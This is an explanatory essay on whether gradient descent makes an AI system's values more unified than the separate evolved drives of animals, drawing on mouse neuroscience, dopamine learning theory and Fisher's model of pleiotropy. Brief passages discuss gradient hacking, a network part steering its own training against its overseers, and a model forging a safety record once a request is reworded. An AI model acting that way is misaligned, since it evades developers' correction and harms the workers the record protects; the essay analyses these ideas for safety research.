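# Shared Weights, Separate Drives: Does Gradient Descent Unify an AI System's Values?

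## What is the claimed difference between evolved drives and learned values?

Animals and artificial neural networks can both have dispositions that favour conflicting actions. A hungry mouse that hears a predator can keep looking for food or run for shelter. A language model asked to write a message that would trick somebody's grandmother out of her bank password can write it or refuse, and its training has pushed it both ways. The mouse's hunger and fear depend on partly separate sensors, neurons and hormones, which evolution fixed. The model's readiness to help and its readiness to refuse are stored in one large set of numbers, and the same training procedure can change any of them. One can argue from this difference that trained networks should end up more single-minded than animals, because nothing in a network protects one motive from the training that strengthens another. Whether they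 do matters for AI safety, since a system with one settled aim and a system with many local ones would go wrong in different ways.

When hunger and fear conflict in laboratory mice, neither simply overrides the other. Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025), in *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling in the tail*, trained mice to leave a shelter and collect a caloric drink from a distant spout. They then added a mock predator that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed an invisible line, though the mouse could still fetch the drink unharmed. The eight sated mice almost stopped collecting the drink, while the nine hungry mice collected more and with less delay. Fear had more influence in the experiment by Miralpeix, Eraso‐Pichot and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothalamic POMC Neurons Gate the Fear‐Feeding Trade‐Off*. They taught mice to associate a tone with foot-shocks,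 withheld food for a day, and played the tone again just as each mouse took its first bite of a pellet. These mice took longer to resume eating than mice that had heard the tone without shocks. Most of the difference in eating occurred in the first two minutes of the seven-minute test.

### How training changes a network

A language model is a neural network, a long calculation that turns input text into numbers, multiplies and adds them over many layers, and converts the result into an output. Most of the multipliers are the network's *weights*, adjustable numbers that determine the output for each input. A large model has billions of weights. They start out random, and training sets them.

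Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the *loss*, which is calculated mainly from the network's outputs. Engineers often add a small penalty on large weights, but the loss usually doesn't otherwise depend on the network's internal organisation. Two networks that produce the same outputs for quite different internal reasons therefore have much the same loss.

A network with a single weight is enough to show the procedure. Let the output be $w$ times the input, let the right answer for the input 2 be 6, and let $w$ start at 1. The output is 2, and if the loss is the squared error, it comes to 16. The *gradient* is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes, here

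$$\frac{dL}{dw} = 2(2w - 6)\cdot 2 = -16.$$

The minus sign means that raising $w$ lowers the loss. *Gradient descent* moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, with a step size $\eta$ that the engineer chooses:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{dL}{dw}.$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the weight goes from 1 to 2.6, the output from 2 to 5.2, and the loss from 16 to 0.64. A few more steps bring $w$ close to 3. In a real network, the gradient is a list with one entry for every weight. One backward pass computes the whole list, and then all the weights change at the same time.

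Developers train language models in stages. During pretraining, the model reads a vast body of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of text, including a con man's letter. In *post-training*, which covers everything after that, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as conversations in which an assistant answers well or declines a dangerous request. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and the update makes highly rated answers more likely. The scorer can be a person, a second model that imitates people's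 ratings, or a program that checks whether code runs.

"One loss" is a simplification, because each training stage has its own objective and a single stage may mix several datasets or rewards. These might cover useful answers, refusals and correct mathematics, perhaps with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was when the stage began. Each step still combines them into one update, which can change every weight being trained. But the mixture changes during training, and at any given moment one part of it may favour compliance while another favours refusal.

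### Drives, values and coalitions

A *drive* is an innate motivational state, such as hunger, with its own sensors, neurons and often hormones. Through much of the twentieth century, psychologists instead pictured a drive as an unpleasant state that pushes an animal to relieve it, as *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* recounts. The definition above is closer to that of the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp. *On the Drive Specificity of Freudian Drives* describes his view that drives are imbalances in bodily regulation, each with "a distinct neural distribution".

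Even one drive has parts. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, separate the *need* for food, which is the shortfall the brain predicts, from the *motivation* to get it. In their model, motivation $M$ builds up from need $N$ once food is within reach, with some leakage:

$$M(t) = \int_{t_0}^{t} \left[a\,N(s) - \text{leak}\right] ds,$$

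where $t_0$ is the moment the food becomes accessible and $a$ collects other influences. The animal acts when $M$ passes a threshold. Recordings from two groups of hypothalamic neurons matched the two quantities. "Hunger" in ordinary speech covers both, and so does "drive" in what follows.

A *learned value* is a disposition, acquired through learning, to steer behaviour towards some kind of outcome. Animals have learned values as well as drives, so the two terms don't neatly separate animals from networks. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised January 2026), Steven Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt, a goal that a person forms through innate drives combined with a lot of learned content. Byrnes estimates that over 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch within a lifetime, and that the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem,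 supplies the innate drives and the reward signals. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the part that learns to a neural network whose weights start random.

On that comparison, a language model's closest equivalent to the innate part is the set of losses and rewards its developers choose, which lie outside the network. A mouse's hunger is active while it decides what to do, but when a language model answers a user, normally no loss is being computed, and only the weights shaped by earlier losses remain.

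A *contextual value* is a learned value that affects behaviour only when certain cues are present. Shard theory, a proposal about how values form in brains and networks, calls it a shard. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary of work by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, describes how one forms. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain registers a reward. That reward strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, so similar thoughts have more influence in similar situations.

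An *internal coalition* is a set of contextual values that favour the same action and together outweigh their rivals. The word does not imply that the values bargain or agree to anything. Suppose a manager tells a model that handles a factory's paperwork to back-date a safety inspection. The instruction triggers a disposition to comply, with a strength of, say, 5. The sight of an official record triggers a disposition towards accuracy, strength 3, and the mention of safety triggers one towards protecting the workers, also 3. Neither of these would prevail alone; together they come to 6, and the model refuses. (The numbers are invented, and nothing guarantees that real dispositions add up so neatly.)

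A list of preferences would record the same refusal only as "declining ranks above forging". The difference shows when the request or the training changes. If the manager asks the model to set field 14 to 3 March, without mentioning safety, the tally is 5 against 3 and the model complies. A single firm preference against forgery would survive that rewording, so long as the model could still tell that it was forging. If retraining cuts the strength of accuracy from 3 to 1, the model forges the original record, although its disposition to protect workers has not changed. However, if one coalition prevailed in nearly every situation, the model's behaviour would be hard to distinguish from that of a model with a single aim.

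### The argument and the rival prediction

With these terms the case for unification takes five lines.

1. Drives have separate machinery, at least in part: their own sensors, neurons and often hormones.
2. Experience does not rewrite that machinery through one common error signal.
3. The learned values in a neural network share weights.
4. One loss can revise all of those weights.
5. So no internal coalition has a protected place in the network, and further training should dissolve coalitions.

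*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a bold case for the biological half of the claim. Atlases of the mouse brain show the greatest variety of neuron types in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the cortex has many neurons but mostly repeats the same types. The preprint proposes that this is because learning tissue is general-purpose and grows by copying, whereas each innate drive or reflex needs its own specialised cells. On this account, drives do change within a lifetime, as puberty, body fat and social rank shift their relative strengths. The preprint compares these shifts to updating variables in a program whose rules stay the same, and contrasts them with the changes resembling gradient descent that it attributes to the cortex.

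Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023) discusses a useful limiting case for learned values, in which a hypothetical part of a network steers the network's own training towards some aim other than low loss. It argues that under idealised gradient descent such a part could hardly form or last. Every weight changes according to its own effect on the loss, so no part with a differentiable connection to the output can avoid being changed. Each update depends only on the current loss, so the part cannot preserve itself by accepting higher loss now for lower loss later. If it makes another part produce a wrong output, the same update changes both parts, the connections between them, the rogue part's inputs, and the other part's influence on the result. An ordinary coalition, which cannot steer its own training, should be even easier to remove wherever it raises the loss. The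 essay offers reasoning but no experiment, and its author reports trying and failing to build toy examples by hand, perhaps for lack of ingenuity.

The rival prediction accepts that gradient descent can change every weight but denies that it will. If a contextual value doesn't affect the output on any training example, the loss does not depend on it, and the gradient is zero for any weight that serves only that value. Months of further training on polite conversation might then leave a model's conduct in, say, automated stock trading unchanged. On this view, a trained network could remain what Filan (2023), introducing a podcast interview with Pope, called "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", which he contrasted with ruthless and coherent optimisation.

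Under both predictions, values that the data bring out and penalise should weaken. The predictions differ on values that the data don't bring out. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog put the question well: when does reinforcing a goal in one scenario change how far the model pursues it in another? If coalitions dissolve in general, training in one context should also weaken rival values in contexts outside the training data, whereas if contextual values survive, behaviour in those contexts should stay roughly the same.

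### Where the premises could fail

Drives are separate only to a degree. *Need-based prioritization of behavior* holds that motivational systems probably never operate in isolation and compete for expression, and *From Reductionism Toward Integration* describes physical connections between the circuits for seemingly unrelated behaviours. In their fear experiment, Miralpeix and colleagues silenced one group of neurons known for curbing appetite, and the mice both froze less and returned to their food sooner, which suggests that hunger and fear are not fully separate.

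Experience also affects drives. According to *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice*, situations that an animal has learned to associate with hunger can make it eat when it has no energy deficit. Situations that signal harm can suppress appetite in an animal that needs food. These effects count against the second premise only if learning changes the drive itself, rather than the cues that activate or override it.

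In a neural network, weights may belong to one network but matter mainly in a few contexts, in which case "shared" overstates how widely they are used. The loss also has limited influence over the weights. Conjecture lists several departures from ideal gradient descent, including the cap engineers put on very large gradients and the flat regions where weights barely change. Its argument also applies only to training in which the model's outputs don't affect what data come next. Reinforcement learning doesn't meet that condition, because the model is updated on answers it wrote.

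Going from "can revise" to "should dissolve" assumes that the training data will expose the coalition. Developers choose much of that data, but they can only choose it to target what they have noticed. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* suggests that a specific, easily noticed behaviour is not hard to train against, because developers can write examples that counter it, while more abstract attitudes and goals could be difficult to change quickly between model generations.

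## How separate is the machinery behind drives?

The argument for unification starts from the claim that drives have separate machinery. Hunger is the best test of that claim, because physiologists can trace most of the process from signals in the blood to the start of eating.

### Hunger and thirst

When a mouse goes without food, its fat tissue releases less of the hormone leptin and its stomach releases more of the hormone ghrelin. Both changes raise the activity of *AgRP neurons*. These cells sit in the arcuate nucleus, at the base of the hypothalamus, and are named after agouti-related protein, which they release. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reviews the evidence that they control eating. Mice search for food and eat intensely when experimenters activate the neurons, and stop eating when experimenters inhibit them.

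Experimenters control one type of cell in this way by giving it a new gene. In *optogenetics*, the gene makes a protein that responds to light delivered into the brain through an optical fibre. In *chemogenetics*, it makes a receptor for a drug that otherwise has little effect. Much of the causal evidence on drives comes from these two methods.

AgRP neurons respond to signs of food as well as to a shortage of it. Their activity drops within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, far too fast for a hormone to be the cause, and learned cues that predict food have the same effect. Kim and colleagues modeled need and motivation separately, and found that AgRP neurons track need while leptin-receptor neurons in the lateral hypothalamus track motivation. As a fasted mouse set off to look for food, AgRP activity began to fall and activity in the lateral neurons began to rise. When the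 food became inaccessible, AgRP activity rose again and activity in the lateral neurons stayed level. Each of these tests used only four or five mice per cell type.

AgRP neurons can cause a meal even though they quieten before it starts, partly because their influence outlasts their activity. If experimenters stimulate these neurons with light and switch it off before offering food, mice still eat heavily.

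Some neurons make a mouse eat without making it hungry. Siemian, Arenivar and colleagues trained mice to distinguish fasting from being full. Activating AgRP neurons in full mice made them respond as if they had fasted, but activating a group of neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that also drives feeding did not. AgRP neurons therefore seem more closely tied to hunger itself than to the act of eating.

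Thirst begins with different sensors, neurons in the subfornical organ, a small structure near the middle of the brain. They respond to the saltiness, volume and pressure of the blood, partly through the hormone angiotensin. *The forebrain thirst circuit drives drinking through negative reinforcement* reports that mice drank voraciously when light activated these neurons, and that signals left the circuit by at least three parallel pathways. Dehydration also activates a single type of excitatory neuron in the nearby median preoptic nucleus. When experimenters activated these cells, mice drank and pressed a lever to get water, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* (2017).

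The two drives also differ in timing. Mice don't drink if stimulation of their thirst neurons ends before the water arrives, whereas stimulating hunger neurons has the lasting effect described above. But thirst is not completely separate from hunger, because signals from the mouth reach the thirst neurons during eating as well as drinking and help them predict how a meal will change the body's fluid balance.

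Hunger and thirst neurons both affect what an animal learns. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, mice avoided the activation of AgRP neurons and came to prefer flavours and places paired with their inhibition. Mice also learned to avoid what was paired with the activation of thirst neurons. On this account, hunger and thirst are unpleasant, and an animal learns to do whatever relieves them. *Hunger neurons drive feeding* argues instead that AgRP activity makes food more rewarding for some time afterwards. Both accounts may be right, since relief and added reward would each teach an animal to eat. On either account, a drive with its own sensors influences a learning process that other drives also use.

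### Hunger against other drives

Burnett, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger-driven motivational state competition*, tested how hunger ranks against other drives in mice. They compared hungry mice with fed ones, and activated AgRP neurons in fed mice to see whether those cells alone could reproduce the effects of fasting. When thirsty mice were offered food and water, they drank if they had eaten but chose food if they were also hungry (Live Science, *Feel Controlled by Your Hunger?*). The other tests set food against the exposed space of an open arena, the odour of a fox and the company of another mouse (Medical Xpress, *Hunger may be more motivating than thirst, anxiety, or fear*, 2016). Hunger weakened the rival behaviour in each case, though often only when the mouse could reach food.

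If hunger simply switched off fear or sociability, it should do so even when no food was available. The effect's dependence on food fits better with the animal comparing the actions open to it. AgRP neurons also responded when a mouse investigated another mouse, which suggests that social information reaches the hunger cells.

*Need-based prioritization of behavior*, a later paper from the same laboratory, varied the strength of hunger. It tested each resident mouse under five appetite conditions, with 16 mice per group, and placed a male or female intruder in its cage. The males that met females had sexual experience but had not ejaculated for at least two days, so their sex drive was not weak. As hunger increased, residents spent less time interacting with intruders of either sex. Intense hunger, especially from direct stimulation of AgRP neurons, also changed the order of their behaviors.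 These effects again depended on food being available.

Experiments on smell give a similar result. Harvard Medical School's *Hunger Cues* describes one in which mice could linger at a port emitting the smell of mouse chow or one emitting pheromones from the opposite sex. Fed mice spent about equal time at each, while hungry mice strongly preferred the chow. Fed mice that had recently met a potential mate preferred the pheromones, but hungry mice that had met one did not.

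Hunger does not always come first. J. Nicholas Betley's team found that hungry mice spent less time licking a chemically inflamed paw, but hunger did not change their reaction to acute pain, The Transmitter reports. Acute pain also reduced appetite and AgRP activity. In the tone experiment by Miralpeix and colleagues, fear delayed eating even after a day without food. The outcome depends on how strong each drive is and what the animal can do about it, so a fixed ranking of drives would predict behaviour badly.

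### Hunger and parental care

The competition between hunger and parental care shows most clearly how one drive can act on the neurons of another. Much of this competition takes place in the medial preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus in front of the arcuate nucleus. Jamieson and Kohl (2026), in *Neural circuits for mammalian parental behaviour*, review decades of experiments in which damage to this area stopped female rats from retrieving pups, grooming them and building nests, without seriously impairing movement or perception.

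In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression*, Cao, Ammari and colleagues (2025) tested female mice that had never met pups. They put two newborn pups in each female's home cage for 15 minutes, and usually repeated the test after six hours without food. Before the fast, the females ignored the pups or looked after them. After it, about 60% attacked them. Hunger did not make the females more likely to attack adult mice, and they did not seem to mistake the pups for food. The activity of AgRP neurons, which falls when a mouse encounters food, rose when a hungry female investigated a pup.

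Activating AgRP neurons also made full female mice attack pups, and inhibiting the neurons made hungry females much less aggressive. AgRP neurons send fibres to more than a dozen targets, and most of these fibres go to only one. This let Cao and colleagues stimulate one pathway at a time. After they stimulated the pathway to the medial preoptic area for 30 minutes, all five full mice attacked pups. Stimulating the pathway to the paraventricular nucleus, another part of the hypothalamus, increased eating but had no effect on behaviour towards pups.

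The chemistry is less settled. AgRP neurons can release GABA, the brain's main fast inhibitory transmitter, and neuropeptide Y (NPY), which acts more slowly. When Cao and colleagues reduced NPY in the pathway to the preoptic area, hungry females took longer to attack but ate as much as before. In brain slices from fed mice, NPY also reproduced part of hunger's effect on preoptic neurons. Cao and colleagues found no evidence of extensive direct GABA connections. However, *A Hypothalamic Circuit that Modulates Feeding and Parenting Behaviors*, a preprint, reports that AgRP neurons directly inhibit one group of preoptic cells, called BRS3 neurons, and that activating this connection shifts mice from parenting to looking for food. Jamieson and Kohl, who both took part in the NPY experiments, now credit both GABA and NPY. The findings are compatible if the GABA connection mostly reaches BRS3 neurons,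 because recordings from the whole area could easily miss it.

Reproductive hormones change how strongly hunger acts on these cells. Hungry female mice were least likely to attack in oestrus, when 32% did, and most likely in metestrus, the next stage of their four- to five-day reproductive cycle, when 70% did. The aggressive females were no hungrier than the others, judging by how much they ate and how much ghrelin was in their blood. But the ratio of progesterone to oestradiol, two ovarian hormones, changed with the cycle, and a higher ratio went with more attacks.

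Cao and colleagues trace the effect to HCN channels, pores in the cell membrane that help preoptic neurons stay active and responsive. The hormone ratio sets how many channels a neuron has, and NPY blocks some of them during a fast. To use invented numbers, suppose a neuron needs 40 working channels to stay responsive and NPY blocks 50. A neuron with 100 channels keeps 50 and still responds to pups, while a neuron with 70 keeps 20 and stops responding. On this account, the hormones determine whether a given amount of hunger is enough to silence the cells that support care, but do not cause aggression by themselves.

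Several tests support this mechanism. Deleting oestradiol receptors in the preoptic area made every hungry female aggressive, compared with the 40% predicted from their cycle stages. Deleting progesterone receptors reduced the share to 23%, compared with a predicted 53%. Deleting either receptor in the arcuate nucleus didn't change behaviour towards pups, so the hormones seem to act on the parenting cells and not on the hunger cells. A drug that blocks HCN channels made full mice aggressive towards pups without making them eat more, although only four mice received it. However, the hormone ratio explains little of the variation in aggression between females ($R^2 = 0.07$ for the fitted curve).

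Care can also suppress feeding. Jamieson and Kohl report that hungry mice eat less when pups are present or when excitatory neurons in the preoptic area are activated. In *A Hypothalamic Circuit*, food-deprived nursing mothers had to choose between food and a chamber with pups and nesting material. They put the pups first, although hunger shortened their bouts of care and disrupted the usual sequence. Hunger therefore affects nursing mothers differently from virgins, acting on a circuit that pregnancy and nursing have already altered.

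Experience also alters parental care. Repeated exposure to pups can turn an indifferent or aggressive virgin female into a reliable caregiver, and fasting then no longer makes her attack them. This learning occurs even in females without ovaries or a pituitary gland, and it increases activity in the preoptic area, which hormones also prepare for motherhood. According to the second premise of the argument for unification, experience does not rewrite the machinery of drives through one common error signal. Parental care shows that experience can change this machinery, not just the cues that trigger it. Whether a common signal is responsible depends on how the brain learns.

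### Neurons that serve several drives

The experiments so far start from a few cell types that researchers chose for their close connection to one drive, so they are likely to find separation. But *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) reviews evidence that activating GABA-releasing neurons in the lateral hypothalamus can make rodents eat, wake up, hunt or act compulsively, depending on the conditions. Korotkova argues that overlapping groups of cells take part in several kinds of behaviour, contrary to the older view that each behaviour has its own module.

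Some neurons in this region become active about two seconds before an animal switches activities, whichever activities those are. Their firing coincides with a rhythm of 15 to 30 cycles per second. When experimenters disrupted this pattern, mice got stuck in what they were doing, such as eating or pursuing another mouse. Several drives therefore seem to share the machinery for switching between them.

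Kim and colleagues linked neurons with leptin receptors to the motivation to eat, and report that activating them increases eating. But according to Korotkova's review, the same kind of neuron reduces food intake in moderately hungry mice, makes mice less anxious, and promotes contact with females even when the mice lack food or water. The population contains several subtypes, so the experiments may have reached different cells, and the test conditions also differed. Until someone separates the subtypes, we learn little about what these cells do by calling them part of "the hunger system".

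Even AgRP neurons may change their role over a lifetime. Science Connected Magazine's *New Evidence Links Hunger Neurons to Social Needs in Early Life* describes experiments by Marcelo Dietrich and colleagues in which isolation activated these neurons in young mice but not in adults. Jamieson and Kohl, reviewing parental care, similarly reject a simple scheme of one circuit per behaviour. In marmosets, cells associated with parenting overlap with cells active during mating, and in mice they overlap with cells active when the animals help other adults.

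A single drive can affect activity across much of the brain. Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded about 24,000 neurons in 34 brain regions while 21 mice worked for water and gradually lost their thirst. When a mouse was thirsty, a cue that predicted water triggered activity that spread through most of the recorded regions. Once the mouse had drunk enough, the same cue had much less effect. When the experimenters then activated thirst-sensing neurons in the hypothalamus of mice that had drunk their fill, activity across the brain returned to the pattern of a thirsty animal.

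This result supports both the view that drives share machinery and the view that they are separate. The thirst state involved much of the brain, including regions that serve many other purposes, so thirst does not run on an isolated circuit. But a small group of specialised cells was enough to restore that state, so a separate trigger had switched the shared machinery into a state that gives water priority.

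In *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, Richman and colleagues (2023) gave mice that were both hungry and thirsty a free choice between food and water at equal distances. The mice took several rewards of one kind in a row, then switched to the other at times that looked random. If the brain simply compared the two needs before each choice, a mouse with nearly equal needs should have alternated often. Neurons in many brain regions carried information about the current goal. This information persisted between choices and predicted what the mouse would do next.

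Their model treats the brain's goal state as a ball on an uneven surface, with one valley for food and another for water. In one dimension the idea comes to

$$dx = -\frac{\partial U(x, h, q)}{\partial x}\,dt + \sigma\,dW,$$

where $x$ is the position of the ball, $U$ the height of the surface, $h$ hunger, $q$ thirst, and $\sigma\,dW$ a small random push. The first term rolls the ball downhill. It therefore tends to stay in one valley, which produces a bout of eating, until a run of random pushes carries it over the ridge. Each bite makes the food valley shallower and an escape more likely. The needs change slowly and shape the surface, while the goal can change quickly.

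On this account, a mouse with two competing drives can behave for minutes at a time as if it had only one. Watching it briefly would not reveal the other drive, and neither would finding a single goal state in the recordings. In The Transmitter, Betley called this kind of prediction "the dream" but pointed out that the model leaves out immediate threats and pain, which can interrupt a meal regardless of the balance between hunger and thirst.

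### Is there one teaching signal?

Most human values, like the wish to get out of debt, are learned, so the comparison with a neural network depends on whether that learning relies on one shared signal. The usual candidate is dopamine, a chemical that neurons in the midbrain release over large parts of the brain.

In the standard theory, dopamine reports a *reward prediction error*, the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got:

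$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s).$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $V(s)$ is the total reward the animal expected from the situation it was in, $V(s')$ is what it expects from the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future reward. Suppose a mouse enters a corridor expecting 2 units of reward, finds 5, and expects nothing more. Then $\delta = 5 - 2 = 3$. Dopamine rises, and the mouse's expectation moves part of the way towards 5, to 2.3 if the learning rate is 0.1. After many visits the mouse expects 5, and the reward no longer produces an error. If the corridor is then empty, $\delta$ is $-5$ and dopamine falls below its normal level.

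The same equation can apply to food, water or company, and experiments connect dopamine to several drives. *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling* links the hunger neurons to dopamine in the striatum, a region involved in learning and choosing actions. When virgin mice are learning to look after pups, dopamine neurons in their ventral tegmental area respond most strongly when they touch a pup, and respond less as the mice get better at retrieving pups. Jamieson and Kohl add that inhibiting those neurons during contact makes the mice worse at retrieval later. A prediction error would produce both the decline with practice and the effect on later retrieval. Mice therefore learn at least part of parental care with help from the same kind of signal they use to learn where to find food.

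One simple way to organise these findings is Byrnes's division of the brain into a *steering subsystem*, which supplies innate drives and rewards, and a *learning subsystem*, which learns from scratch and includes the cortex and striatum. Hunger and thirst fit this scheme well. The preoptic area fits less neatly, because caring for pups changes it, and AgRP neurons respond to learned cues as well as to hormones. The division is useful for describing what each part mostly does, but learning also affects the steering subsystem.

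Dopamine neurons are less uniform than the standard theory assumed. In recordings, neighbouring neurons responded to different aspects of a task. To explain this, Lee and colleagues (2024) propose in *A feature-specific prediction error model explains dopaminergic heterogeneity* that each neuron computes a prediction error from only some features of the situation, such as the animal's position or a particular sight. The neurons would then all predict reward, but from different features. The model accounts for existing recordings, so it shows that such an arrangement could work, but it doesn't establish that the brain uses it.

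Greenstreet and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, went further and manipulated the signal. Mice learned to move one way or the other according to a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine followed an *action prediction error*, which measures how unexpected a movement is given the animal's habits, regardless of whether the movement is rewarded. Changing this signal changed learning, because the signal strengthened whichever pairing of sound and movement the mouse kept repeating. A mouse could not learn from this signal alone which movement was rewarded, but alongside the usual reward prediction error, the signal helped make a rewarded response habitual. Kamath and colleagues found that hunger affects exploration by suppressing dopamine in the same part of the striatum, so a drive can also influence one dopamine signal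 more than others.

So human learned values probably share several related teaching signals rather than one. None of these signals works exactly like a gradient. Dopamine is broadcast without a separate instruction for each connection, and it mostly affects connections that were active shortly before. It can revise many learned values over a lifetime, but less precisely than gradient descent adjusts each weight.

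### Which parts are separate

The first premise holds best for the parts that detect a need and start a response. Leptin carries information about fat, and angiotensin carries information about fluid. They act on different neurons, and activating those neurons is enough to start eating or drinking. The machinery becomes less separate as the signals get closer to producing behaviour. Hunger signals act directly on the parental circuit, the lateral hypothalamus helps an animal switch between many kinds of activity, and the animal uses much of the same brain to learn about, plan for and walk to whatever it needs.

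Hunger has separate sensors, so learning can outweigh its signal without removing the source. A person can learn to fast for days or to find most food disgusting, but their leptin still falls as they lose fat. Thrift has no such source. It depends on connections that later learning can change, and in that respect it is more like a learned value in a neural network than like hunger. But people also have drives that keep supplying rewards throughout life, which trained networks usually lack. A person who loses the habit of thrift and then spends a winter cold and hungry for lack of savings may well learn it again.

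Most of the causal evidence for this division comes from mice, often in groups of fewer than ten. The hormonal control of hunger has stronger support in people. Korotkova notes that disrupting leptin receptors leads to overeating and obesity in humans as well as in animals. For learned values, the human evidence is mostly brain imaging. For example, mothers' reward regions often respond more strongly to their own infant than to a stranger's, which is consistent with a shared teaching signal but cannot show that the signal taught them to care.

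## Why would evolution build separate drives when gradient descent need not?

Evolution and learning act on different things, so a dieter's leptin falls regardless of what the dieter has learned. Natural selection changes which genomes are common in a population. A genome guides the growth of a brain, the brain learns from experience, and the animal leaves many or few offspring. Gradient descent, by contrast, directly changes the weights of the network that will act.

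### Genomes, brains and behaviour

A genome is far too small to list what a brain should know or want. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which could hold about 750 megabytes, while the brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. Genes can specify cell types, rough wiring, the rules by which connections change, and which events are rewarding, but the strengths of most individual connections have to come from experience. For example, a child who tastes ice cream learns to want more because innate circuits respond to the sugar and fat, though no gene encodes a liking for ice cream itself.

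Offspring would be a poor reward for that kind of learning, because they arrive long after most of the behaviour that led to them and an animal can't easily tell which of its actions helped. Evolution instead produced rewards for things that usually came before successful reproduction, such as food, water, warmth and sex. Engineers do the same when an agent's real goal is too distant to learn from, and call it *reward shaping*. A body also needs separate sensors for lack of food and lack of water, because no amount of food corrects dehydration. This doesn't explain why so much of the response to each need depends on specialised cells, when general-purpose tissue might have worked.

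In language-model training, the error on each token directly adjusts the weights, and a developer can stop at any point, look at the model's behaviour and change the data. Natural selection cannot correct an animal during its life. The contrast is imperfect, though. Developers revise their reinforcement-learning scorers based on how earlier models turned out, which adds a slow outer loop a little like evolution's. A language model can also pick up a new task from the text of one conversation while its weights stay fixed. If that counts as learning within a lifetime, then training the weights corresponds to evolution. Either way, gradient descent sets connection strengths directly, while a genome mostly doesn't.

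### Pleiotropy and the cost of complexity

*Pleiotropy*, the effect of one gene on several traits, is the biological counterpart of shared weights. For example, the agouti gene in mice normally affects coat colour, but in "lethal yellow" mice a mutation switches it on throughout the body. These mice have yellow fur, overeat and become obese. In the hypothalamus, the agouti protein blocks the same receptors as agouti-related protein, a relative that hunger neurons release.

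The more traits a mutation affects, the more likely it is to spoil something. Ronald Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, put numbers on this in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Picture an animal's $n$ traits as coordinates, so that the animal is a point in a space with $n$ dimensions, and the best combination of traits is another point at distance $d$. A mutation moves the animal a distance $r$ in a random direction. Let $a$ be the part of that movement that points towards the optimum. By Pythagoras, the new squared distance is

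$$(d-a)^2 + (r^2-a^2) = d^2 - 2da + r^2.$$

The mutation helps only if this comes to less than $d^2$, which requires $a > r^2/2d$. A random direction spreads the movement over all $n$ dimensions, so for large $n$ the value of $a$ follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $r/\sqrt{n}$. The probability that the mutation helps is therefore

$$P \approx 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{2d}\right),$$

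where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a mutation a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum, so that $r/d = 0.1$. It helps about 44% of the time with 10 traits, 31% with 100 and 6% with 1,000. With 10,000 traits, it helps about three times in ten million. Very small mutations help almost half the time however many traits there are, but they achieve very little.

Fisher's formula gives only how often a mutation helps. Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, calculated how fast fitness rises and found a much larger penalty for having more traits. With more traits, a helpful mutation also brings a smaller gain, because less of the change is in the direction that improves fitness. A new mutation with a small advantage usually dies out by chance before it can spread. For mutations of a given size, the rate of adaptation therefore falls at least as fast as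 $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of traits, so an organism with ten times as many traits adapts at most a tenth as fast.

This model assumes that every mutation affects every trait. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argued that in real organisms most of a gene's effects fall within one group of traits that serve the same function, which makes adaptation easier. In sticklebacks, for example, the gene Pitx1 helps build the pelvis, jaw and pituitary gland, but a separate stretch of DNA switches it on in the pelvis. Chan and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive Evolution of Pelvic Reduction in Sticklebacks*, found that several freshwater populations had lost their pelvic spines by losing this switch, while the gene kept working elsewhere. In mice, Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008) found that most of the genomic regions they studied affected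 only a small share of skeletal traits. They concluded that higher organisms may entirely avoid the slower adaptation that Orr predicted for complex organisms.

However, modules help less than one might expect. Suppose an animal has 1,000 traits in 100 modules of ten, and each mutation affects one module. If every module is equally far from its optimum, each is off by only a tenth of the animal's total distance. A mutation of the size used above is as large as the module's distance from its optimum and still helps only 6% of the time.

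Now suppose only one module needs retuning, perhaps hunger after food has become scarce. A mutation in that module helps 44% of the time, but only one mutation in 100 affects it, so helpful mutations are about 13 times rarer than they would be without modules. But each brings roughly 17 times the gain, and a mutation with a larger gain is less likely to be lost by chance. On this calculation, separate machinery is an advantage when the environment changes one demand at a time. *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity* (Welch and Waxman, 2003) tested Orr's result against several changes to the model and likewise found that modular mutations reduce the disadvantage of complexity only to a limited extent.

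### A step with a computed direction

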